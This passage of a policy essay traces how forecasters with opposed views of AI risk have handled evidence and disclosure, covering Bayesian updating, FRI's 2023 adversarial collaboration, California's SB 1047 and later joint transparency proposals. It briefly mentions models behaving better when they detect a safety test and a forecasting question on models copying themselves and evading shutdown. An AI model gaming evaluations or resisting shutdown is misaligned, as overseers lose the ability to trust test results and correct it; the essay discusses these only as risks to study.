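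The theorem covers quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. For some standard kinds of evidence, a person's new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the evidence. If *α* is the weight on the evidence, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are two people's prior estimates, the first person expects the second's new estimate to be (1 − *α*)*m*₂ + *αm*₁. Suppose an optimist expects 10 serious AI incidents a year and a pessimist expects 50. If incident reports deserve a weight of 0.5, the optimist expects the pessimist's estimate to fall to 30, or to 18 if better reports deserve a weight of 0.8.

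A test can push opposed forecasters further apart if its results cannot be ranked from reassuring to alarming. Kartik and colleagues give an example with three states, which could stand for no danger, moderate danger and severe danger. The test shows only whether the danger is moderate. An optimist is sure there is no danger, and a pessimist is sure it is either moderate or severe. The optimist expects the test to rule out moderate danger, which would leave the pessimist convinced that the danger is severe.

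A clean result on an AI safety test could mean that the model is safe, or that it detected the test and behaved better than it otherwise would. Someone who already distrusts the model might therefore find a perfect record more worrying than a few minor faults.

A single probability also represents ignorance poorly. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might have one, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind. A person with such a wide range may want evidence to narrow it, without expecting to persuade anyone.

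### Agreeing on a test without agreeing on a response

People who agree to gather evidence may still disagree about what to do with it, and the evidence can create a policy disagreement that did not exist before. Under the invented payoffs used earlier to compare policies, immediate restriction is better than no rule once the probability of danger passes 25 percent. Before the test, the pessimist puts that probability at 20 percent and the sceptic at 0.12 percent, so neither wants restrictions. A warning raises the pessimist's estimate above 25 percent but the sceptic's only to 1.2 percent, so only the pessimist now wants them.

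The sceptic's interest in the test depends on what the pessimist would do without it. If the pessimist is making the decision and would not restrict AI without a test, the sceptic would rather have no test, since it could only lead to restrictions that the sceptic thinks needless. But a pessimist who started at 30 percent would restrict AI at once and lift the restrictions if the test gave no warning. The sceptic thinks there is a 91 percent chance that it would give none, and so should want the test badly. Optimists therefore have more reason to support disclosure when the movement for restrictions is strong.

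Kartik and colleagues' work also suggests a reason to make testing compulsory. In one of their models, the more informative a test is, the fewer sellers choose to take it. Each seller knows something about its own quality and can pay for a test, and buyers judge it by whether it took the test and how it did. Better sellers take the test, so buyers think well of any seller that does. The weakest of these sellers knows it is worse than buyers assume and expects an accurate test to correct them, so it has less reason to take one.

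If AI developers behave like the sellers in the model, a voluntary scheme has to trade the quality of its tests against the number of companies that take part, while a mandate can have both. The model is simpler than the AI industry, because its sellers care only about the price buyers will pay and the cost of the test, whereas developers may also publish results to influence regulators.

In a related model, a company can spend money to make itself look better than it is. When its audience has better information from elsewhere, the company gains less from exaggerating, so it spends less on it. Kartik and colleagues extend the idea to several reporters with opposing biases, such as lobbyists or media outlets, and find that each reveals more when the others reveal more. This supports disclosure laws that also help outside researchers and whistleblowers, whose information may make developers'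 own reports more candid.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

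Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were specialists. All 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in an FRI tournament the year before. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The study team found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The groups are clear examples of optimists and pessimists, although some of the sceptics regarded even a 1 percent risk as high.

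The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with a member of the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

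Neither group moved far. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

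The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 questions and longer ones on four. For each question, they estimated the chance of a yes and how a yes would change their forecast of catastrophe, and the researchers calculated how a no would change it. The researchers then estimated how much each answer would narrow the gap between any sceptic and any concerned participant.

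METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question expected to produce the most agreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. A transparency mandate could make such a finding public. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, the median pair on this question was two people the study calls Blake and Yael.

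| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast after a no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

As in the invented example, a warning would widen the gap and its absence would narrow it. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap after the answer at 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5 percent on a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Averaging the two gaps directly, weighted by the pair's combined 22 percent chance of a yes, gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about one point. On either calculation, the best question they found would leave almost all of the disagreement in place.

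This is partly because a person's possible future forecasts, weighted by their likelihood, must average out to the present one. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent therefore cannot think there is more than a 10 percent chance of it rising above 1 percent. The median sceptic would raise their forecast tenfold, to 1 percent, if METR found these abilities, but thought there was only a 1 percent chance that it would. Most of the agreement the researchers expected would come from pessimists lowering their forecasts after several quiet years.

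The concerned participants most wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and in AI systems that sought power in practice. For each group, the most informative question due to be resolved by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. One such question, whether leading alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk, would be expected to increase disagreement. Most participants thought the researchers were unlikely to do this, and if they did not, the concerned participants would become even more worried. The median sceptic's estimate would stay the same either way.

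This suggests that publication alone may not change minds. A sceptic may discount a report that only safety researchers have interpreted, and a pessimist may discount one that only generalist forecasters have read.

One forecasting question was whether the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before release. The median estimate was 80 percent among the concerned participants and 10 percent among the sceptics, but learning the answer would not have changed either group's median forecast of catastrophe. These were ten-minute forecasts, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the view that people learn little about the danger from a law meant to produce evidence until the results arrive.

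The groups agreed more about the longer term. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median forecast was 30 percent among sceptics and 40 percent among concerned participants. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Test results from the 2020s can do little to settle a disagreement about what will happen centuries later.

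The study is clearly limited as a guide to what disclosure could achieve. It was small, and the researchers deliberately chose participants who disagreed. The researchers asked about one question at a time, so they could not tell how people would respond to several surprising events together. Participants also had to guess how they would react to evidence they had not yet seen, whereas by 2026 experts had real incidents and test results to consider.

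### When people read the same evidence differently

Kartik and colleagues assume that people agree on what a test result means, but the participants in FRI's study often did not. If Blake and Yael agreed on how strongly a yes indicated danger, their odds of catastrophe would be higher after a yes than after a no by the same factor. Instead, Blake's odds would be about 12 percent higher and Yael's about 82 percent higher.

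Some participants drew opposite conclusions from the same result. Most thought it would be bad news if METR found that AI models had dangerous abilities, but a few concerned participants said this would reassure them, because it would show that testers could catch the problem in time. One sceptic thought the models might barely have the abilities, and that the finding would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Ten of the 22 participants also thought that world economic growth above 15 percent in any year before 2070 would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, while eight thought it would mean a lower risk and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

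More evidence may not resolve differences of this kind. Economists often assume that people hold similar beliefs because enough shared experience will remove their disagreements, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz note in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*. Earlier theorems show that beliefs do merge as signals accumulate if people know how likely each signal is in each state of the world. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (2016), the same three economists show that if people are even slightly unsure of those likelihoods, their beliefs can remain far apart after they see the same endless series of signals.

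A simplified example shows how such a small doubt can matter. Two people each start with a 50 percent estimate that an AI is dangerous. They agree that a dangerous AI would almost certainly fail about 90 percent of tests and a benign one about 9 percent, but each allows a tiny chance that they have misjudged the tests. After thousands of reports, the failure rate settles at 40 percent, which neither expected.

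The optimist had thought a benign AI had one chance in 1,000 of producing that rate, because the tests might be oversensitive, and a dangerous one had one chance in 10,000. The pessimist had thought the reverse, because the tests might miss most faults. The optimist therefore ends at a 9 percent probability of danger and the pessimist at 91 percent, although they began with the same estimate. Further reports at the same rate change neither figure. Being a hundred times surer of the tests would not have brought the two closer either, because only the ratio between the two chances affects the result.

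Acemoglu and colleagues also work out when a small doubt leads to lasting disagreement and when it does not. In the example, both people would have drawn much the same conclusion from a failure rate close to 9 or 90 percent. The risk of lasting disagreement comes from results that nobody had thought about carefully beforehand, and a new technology is likely to produce many of them.

### Recording predictions in advance

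A disclosure rule can reduce this problem if it makes people say what a result would mean before they see it. Adversarial collaborators already do this. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a use of the method to compare theories of consciousness, describes it as designing experiments for which each theory has a prediction. A law could require a developer to state before a test what result it expects and what result would lead it to delay release. A public agency could also invite optimists and pessimists to file their own forecasts for the same test. In the example above, the two people would have discovered before the first report that they disagreed about what a 40 percent failure rate would mean, and they could have looked for a test that would resolve their disagreement.

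The disclosures would also need to show how reliable the tests are. A developer could report how often a test finds faults that researchers have planted, which would help readers tell a safe model from a weak test. Incident reports need a fixed definition of an incident and a figure for how widely people use the system. Without these, optimists can attribute a rise in reported incidents to wider use or better reporting, while pessimists can dismiss a fall as concealment.

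Recorded predictions would also show over time whose forecasts were better, but it would take many of them. On the METR question, the median pessimist put the chance of a yes at 25 percent and the median sceptic at 1 percent. A yes would count heavily for the pessimists, who gave it 25 times the probability. A no, even after years without a warning, would do little to show that the sceptics are better forecasters, since they gave it 99 percent and the pessimists gave it 75 percent.

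Rivals may also struggle to find a test that matters equally to both. The consciousness researchers found that when an experiment is designed mainly for one theory, another theory may need extra assumptions to predict the result, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Opponents may then settle for testing a side issue. An AI sceptic who expects danger only after 2100 has the same difficulty predicting the result of a test of this year's models.

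Experience in other fields suggests that the method changes some minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a shift, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own account held and when their opponent's did.

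## 2024 to 2025: opponents write joint proposals for disclosure

FRI's pessimists and sceptics barely changed one another's forecasts. In 2024 and 2025, some prominent opponents in the AI debate set their forecasts aside and listed policies they could both support. The first such list followed a dispute over a California bill that required much more than disclosure.

### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

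The bill combined a disclosure rule, an audit rule and a safety standard. It would have required developers to publish their safety protocols, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. From 2026 it would have required them to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

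Developers would have judged the risk of their own models and could have released them without official approval, but would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement within 30 days of release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered. Some of the most useful evidence would have stayed out of public view. For example, a developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but would not have had to publish the results.

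Researchers split roughly by camp. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and Yann LeCun opposed it. Companies' positions were harder to predict. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", yet his company lobbied against the bill. Digital Trends reported that Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, said it was a tough call but thought California should probably pass the bill.

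According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI objected that the bill regulated how developers build models instead of the harm people do with them, and predicted that it would hamper innovation. OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Brookings saw a genuine disagreement over whether to regulate development or use, but found that opponents had also misrepresented the bill, for instance on how confident a developer had to be that its model was safe.

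Two former OpenAI employees replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote that the company had made them choose between giving up their right to criticise it and losing millions of dollars in shares. They argued that the public needed accurate information and could not rely on what companies chose to disclose. In their view, developers had already promised most of what SB 1047 required, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and the bill would mainly add a duty to show that they kept those promises. OpenAI's opposition therefore suggests that a company may accept a practice and still resist a legal duty to follow it.

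Dean Ball had opposed the bill since the spring. In April, in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, Ball (2024) called parts of it science fiction "codified in law". The version he read required developers to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability, which he thought very hard to do for a general-purpose tool. Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August and settled on a standard of "reasonable care", but Ball still objected. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he asked readers to imagine a similar law in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh, that held computer makers responsible for any major harm people did with a computer. He thought the industry would be worse today if such a law had passed.

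The requirement to publish a safety protocol was much less divisive. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered transparency the main thing the bill added to existing law. On a Lawfare podcast, Ball called transparency about safety plans a good idea for the whole industry, partly because the plans would help establish what reasonable care meant.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by cost and computing power, regardless of where people used them. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he did not object to publishing safety protocols, but he wanted any law to rest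 on empirical evidence about how AI was developing. In 2025, supporters of SB 53 turned this demand into an argument for disclosure. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of SB 1047, to propose guardrails for future legislation.

### Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal

Ball and Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in *Time* on 15 October 2024. Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Kokotajlo led the AI Futures Project. They wrote that they still disagreed about SB 1047 but had found in private conversation that they largely agreed about the current state of AI.

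Ball and Kokotajlo began with how little anyone knew. Some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expected something like a new species, smarter than humans. The leading companies had largely stopped publishing their most advanced research, so outsiders could not tell what they would be regulating. Ball and Kokotajlo warned that a misinformed public might pass laws that did more harm than good, or might do nothing when a response was needed.

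They also warned that a company might build a system capable of changing the world while only its staff and a few senior officials knew about it. They considered such an imbalance of power incompatible with a republic, whether or not the system was safe. This argument holds under any forecast in which AI becomes powerful.

Their four measures were:

1. A developer would announce major new capabilities. The federal AI Safety Institute, which then tested models for the government, could make the announcement without naming the company.
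2. It would publish its training goals. Outsiders could then find mistakes in them, and people would know what guided the systems used in their economy and government.
3. It would publish its safety cases, so that scientists could criticise them.
4. It would have to respect protections for whistleblowers. Ball and Kokotajlo took the wording in the final version of SB 1047 as their starting point and thought it reasonably close to ideal.

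They preferred transparency to other regulation because they saw it as "lower-downside" and more likely to win wide support. They did not estimate its costs, but the comparison with SB 1047 shows what they probably meant. If AI turns out to be fairly harmless, a company that has published an unnecessary safety case has wasted some staff time, while a company that has held back a useful model has lost income and deprived its customers of the model's benefits.

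Kokotajlo had to leave out much of what he had supported in August, including the yearly audits, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The proposal also allowed companies to adopt each measure voluntarily, although he had recently written that voluntary disclosure was not enough. In return, he gained three disclosures that SB 1047 had not required: new capabilities, training goals and public safety cases. Ball accepted that some of these might become legal duties, but the proposal left out developer liability for users' actions, one of his main objections to the bill.

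One weakness of the first measure is that each developer's own safety plan would determine which capabilities count as major. A company with a vague plan or high thresholds would have little to announce. Anonymity is also a problem, because the public would learn that a dangerous capability existed, but journalists and customers would not know which company to question.

### Common ground between other factions

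Opponents had looked for shared policies before, though in a different dispute. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024), published on 27 August 2024, a day before the Assembly voted on SB 1047, addressed the feud between AI "doomers" and "ethicists". The doomers feared existential catastrophe, while the ethicists were concerned with harm that AI was already doing, such as surveillance and miserable working conditions for the people who prepare its data. Many ethicists dismissed the talk of catastrophe as hype, and many doomers thought present harms trivial by comparison. Arnold and Toner, both from CSET, argued that the quarrel mainly helped industry lobbyists, who opposed practical controls whatever the motive for them.

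They proposed that both groups campaign for more technical expertise in government, better methods for measuring AI, independent audits and clear liability for harm. They also wanted a public system for tracking incidents, with the power to investigate them, and a requirement that developers disclose their training data, internal test results and risk management. The government could create demand for auditors by requiring certification for some of the AI systems that federal agencies buy. A public board could oversee the auditors, as one already does for the firms that audit listed companies.

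Their argument for disclosure depends partly on future systems resembling present ones. If stronger models share important features with today's, a fault reported now reveals both a current harm and a way a later model might fail. The doomers learn less from the report if later models work very differently, though the ethicists still benefit.

This list was longer than the one Ball and Kokotajlo published seven weeks later, although both pairs of opponents disagreed sharply about catastrophe. Doomers and ethicists both wanted the government to regulate AI, so they could discuss liability and audits, whereas Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about regulation. How much opponents can propose jointly seems to depend more on their attitude to regulation than on how far apart their forecasts are.

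### "No regret" without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argued for transparency on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that governments should not base policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because they saw no sound way to estimate it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from a record of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. AI risk has neither a comparable record nor a precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

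They consider the rest of the calculation no more certain. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost when a policy restricts AI, and the value people place on avoiding extinction depends on their moral views. Some, for example, would count everyone who might live in the future if humanity survives.

They therefore proposed two tests that need no probabilities. The first, value pluralism, is to prefer policies that people with very different values can accept and avoid restrictions on freedom that some could reasonably reject. The second, robustness, is to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions prove wrong. This closely resembles the no-regrets test.

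Narayanan and Kapoor argued that requiring licences to build powerful AI fails both tests. It restricts freedom based on a disputed forecast, and if AI is a normal technology, it makes things worse by concentrating the market in a few companies. Making models freely available also fails the robustness test, because it would help society adapt to normal AI but might make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Since measures against one danger can increase the other, the two researchers doubted that compromise between the camps would work in general. They made an exception for transparency, which they called "unconditionally helpful". Industry and outsiders still have to bargain over how much companies reveal, but the researchers saw this as mostly separate from the dispute about catastrophe.

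A legal duty to publish restricts a company's freedom, so a strict opponent of regulation could still say it fails the first test. But it interferes much less than a licence, because the company can keep building and selling what it likes.

Narayanan and Kapoor sorted policies for resilience into four groups:

- Measures for society in general protect the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
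- Prerequisites give governments and engineers the means to act. They include transparency requirements for developers of "high-stakes" AI, funding for research on risks and more technical expertise in government.
- Direct measures that help under any forecast include early warning systems, reports of harmful events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Measures that help only if AI is normal include promoting competition and open models. They might make a superintelligence harder to control.

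They called the first three groups "no regret" policies and hoped that people with widely different beliefs could agree on them. They would pursue the last group cautiously and be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected most of AI's benefits and risks to arise when people deploy it, so they most wanted information about AI in use and had less reason than Kokotajlo to ask what developers were doing with unreleased models. They pointed out that strikingly little was known about how criminals and other hostile users employ AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, draws on news reports and so misses whatever journalists overlook.

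### The joint statement of November 2025

*AI 2027* appeared in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, and readers soon tried to find a position between them. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that combining the two might be incoherent because each relied on a different account of how technology changes society. They expected that if they were wrong, they would be completely wrong. They thought agreeing on policy mattered more than agreeing on beliefs, and noted that even the easy policies would be very hard to carry out.

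The joint statement grew out of a CSET workshop in July 2025. Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on his conversations with both groups. Kokotajlo, Larsen and their colleague Eli Lifland revised it with Narayanan and Kapoor until all were satisfied. Asterisk published the statement that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

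The first five of the statement's 11 points are mainly forecasts, and the rest concern policy. Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them and faster. Both groups accept that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would stop being one if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They disagree about whether this will happen. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon.

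In point 8, the signatories say developers of the most advanced models "should be required" to be open about their safety measures. Independent auditors should regularly evaluate the models during and at the end of training, and developers should release detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. The signatories also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for independent researchers, so that companies cannot easily punish them for testing a model.

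Point 9 is that governments should build the expertise to track what AI can do and how it spreads. Officials could evaluate models themselves, especially where national security is involved, and organise defences that only others can put in place.

Point 11 concerns an "intelligence explosion", the rapid gains that the *AI 2027* team expects from recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could improve itself all the way to superintelligence, and expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to prevent an explosion. But both groups agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, a worry Ball and Kokotajlo had already raised. They want the public to learn quickly what the latest systems can do, what rules companies try to instil in them, how companies control them, and what incidents and safety tests have revealed.

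Beyond disclosure, the five agree that researchers have not solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They do not propose a law to enforce any of this.

### Test results that both sides expected

The signatories also all expected most existing benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare models, to saturate within a few years, meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on them. They considered it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Their forecast included difficult tests of software engineering and research, and even benchmarks promoted as measures of general intelligence, such as ARC-AGI. The third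 version of ARC-AGI became an early test of the forecast in 2026.

They disagree about what such results would show. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the ability they are supposed to. A model that outperforms experts on coding problems may still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team accepts that high scores exaggerate practical ability but thinks the gap is smaller. It regards some benchmarks, including one that tests AI research tasks, as important evidence of how soon AI could take over AI research.

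High scores can therefore do little to settle the argument between them. If both sides had given saturation by 2028 the same hypothetical 80 percent chance, then by Bayes' rule its arrival would not favour either view. Failures at simple tasks would not help much either, because none of the five would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

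Benchmark scores are among the easiest facts for a developer to disclose, but a mandate that mainly produced scores would do little to settle this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that disappointment with GPT-5 should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. Their forecast depends on how slowly society adopts new technology.

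They accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and the joint statement quotes the passage in which they say so. Both groups were also working on measures that could show early on which of their two predicted futures was happening. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, planned to extend their public ranking of AI agents to show when agents had become reliable enough to make major effects possible.

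### A shared policy or a shared word

The table compares SB 1047 with the three proposals that followed. The reasons in the column for Ball and Kokotajlo come from an argument they made together, which the table divides between the camps.

| | SB 1047 (August 2024) | Ball and Kokotajlo (October 2024) | Narayanan and Kapoor (April 2025) | Joint statement (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers disclose | Safety protocol, audit report, incidents, yearly statement of compliance | New capabilities, training goals, safety cases | Harmful events; other contents left open | Safety measures and the case for safety, capabilities, training rules, incidents, test results |
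| To whom | Redacted protocol and audit report to the public; the rest to the attorney general | The public | Mainly the public | The public |
| Outside audits | Yes, yearly | No | Not among the listed policies | Yes, during and after training |
| Optimists' reason | Ball opposed the bill but liked its published safety plans | To avoid badly informed laws | To prepare for risks even if their own forecast is wrong | Openness helps even without strong AGI |
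| Pessimists' reason | To make companies prove that they keep their promises | To avoid inaction and secret systems | No pessimist took part | To detect an intelligence explosion |

Whistleblower protection is the clearest case of agreement on a policy. All four texts include it, and Ball and Kokotajlo endorsed wording, already passed by a legislature, under which an employee could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the attorney general even if the company had broken no law. In each text, people who disagree about most other rules also support requiring frontier developers to publish a document on how they keep their models safe, though they describe that document differently.

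The joint statement groups audits with transparency, but Ball did not sign it, and his proposal with Kokotajlo left audits out. A legislator who cites both texts as support for "transparency" could therefore be describing two different laws. The texts also differ on legal force. Ball and Kokotajlo would accept voluntary commitments, whereas the joint statement would make at least some openness compulsory.

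The texts also differ on whom a law should cover. SB 1047 covered the largest and most expensive models, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote of "high-stakes" systems, which could include a modest program that decides who receives welfare benefits. The joint statement covers frontier developers, and most of the information it requests concerns how companies build and test their models. That suits the pessimists, who expect the danger to begin inside the companies. The optimists' questions about who uses AI and for what get less attention, mostly through a request that governments track how AI spreads.

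The five signatories also represent only some of the optimists. Google, Meta and the investors who want no new rules did not sign, and a text written by researchers cannot bind a company.

The joint statement leaves open what should happen after an alarming disclosure. It sets no threshold at which a government would add a stricter rule, and no penalty for a company whose safety report is unconvincing. If a developer disclosed that its AI systems did nearly all of its research, both groups would consider this important evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that governments should be ready to change course on open models if AI's trajectory changes, but they and the *AI 2027* team have not agreed on what the new course would be.

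## 2025: lack of evidence becomes an argument for a disclosure law

The joint proposals were not binding, and California still had no frontier AI law because Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, partly for lack of empirical evidence. Over the next year, academics who had asked for more evidence and academics who feared delay both recommended that governments require developers to disclose more. California's legislature then passed a law based on that reasoning.

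### A high standard of proof

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that governments should require strong evidence for "highly committal" AI policies. They feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They placed themselves between people who wanted strong regulation against extreme risks and people who wanted none.

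All 17 signatories listed a university or research institute as their affiliation. They included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had supported the bill, did not sign.

The signatories treated transparency more favourably than other rules. They wrote that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and suggested a registry of capable models. But they listed questions for further study, including which models to cover, what to tell the public and what to show only to the government. They found no solid evidence for the computing-power thresholds already in American and European rules.

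They also called for a "blueprint" that would match policy responses to possible future conditions, such as a particular dangerous capability or a proven harm. People who disagreed about how likely a condition was could still agree on what to do if it arose.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that requiring too much evidence before regulating delays the rules that would produce it. They argued that the existing evidence is biased because companies publish selectively and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. For example, it is fairly easy to stop a model from insulting a demographic group, but harder to detect the subtler prejudices that remain in its choice of words. Much of the research also comes from companies that new rules would affect, so a legislature that waits for better evidence depends on people who may have little reason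 to produce it.

They accused the signatories of a similar fault. Five of the 17 had ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks, that the statement did not mention. An October 2024 update disclosed that several signatories had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. A legislator would want to know about these ties before accepting a call for more proof, even though the ties don't refute the argument.

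Casper and colleagues based their own argument on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a label for it is process regulation. If scientists know little about the ingredient, that may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label now.

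Casper and colleagues applied this to the disputed computing thresholds. A badly chosen threshold could keep a useful product off the market if it determines which models a company may release, but if it only determines which companies must register their models, a mistake means some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They considered that burden practically negligible compared with the possible harms of AI.

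They proposed 15 objectives for rules of this kind, which fall into five groups:

- A public institute would study risks, evaluate systems and collect good practice.
- Developers would register their frontier systems, even those they did not plan to release, and document how each should behave and how much computing power they used.
- Developers would report on their own risk assessments, an outside assessment, their plans to reduce risk, their security, their shutdown procedures and the effects of their systems after release.
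- The public would see redacted versions of these documents and the authorities would see the full ones. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors.
- Labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt incident reports would supply information that the documents left out.

The objective on shutdown shows how little such a rule can require. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Casper and colleagues would only require a developer to document whether it has a shutdown procedure, so a developer without one could comply by disclosing that it has none.

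The outside assessment amounts to an audit rule, but even a duty only to document can create evidence that would not otherwise exist. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent may later read the document to a jury. This gives companies a reason not to look closely at their own risks, and a duty to assess and record those risks weakens that reason.

By their count, the United States fully met only one of the 15 objectives in February 2025, by having an AI safety institute. The European Union met nine. No jurisdiction they examined let courts compare developers' documents the way they proposed.

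Casper and colleagues answered the complaint that the objectives would burden developers by saying that leading companies had already promised to do many of these things. They accepted that disclosure might also lead to stricter rules or lawsuits, but argued that this would happen only if the information persuaded people to act, and that a democratic society should not be protected from information about the products it uses.

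This second answer assumes that officials will read the information correctly, so it does not remove the optimists' fear of false alarms.

### The California report

Newsom's working group published a draft of the California report in March 2025 and the final version in June. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They did not endorse any bill.

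In the report, Bommasani and colleagues interpreted the governor's request for evidence broadly, counting simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

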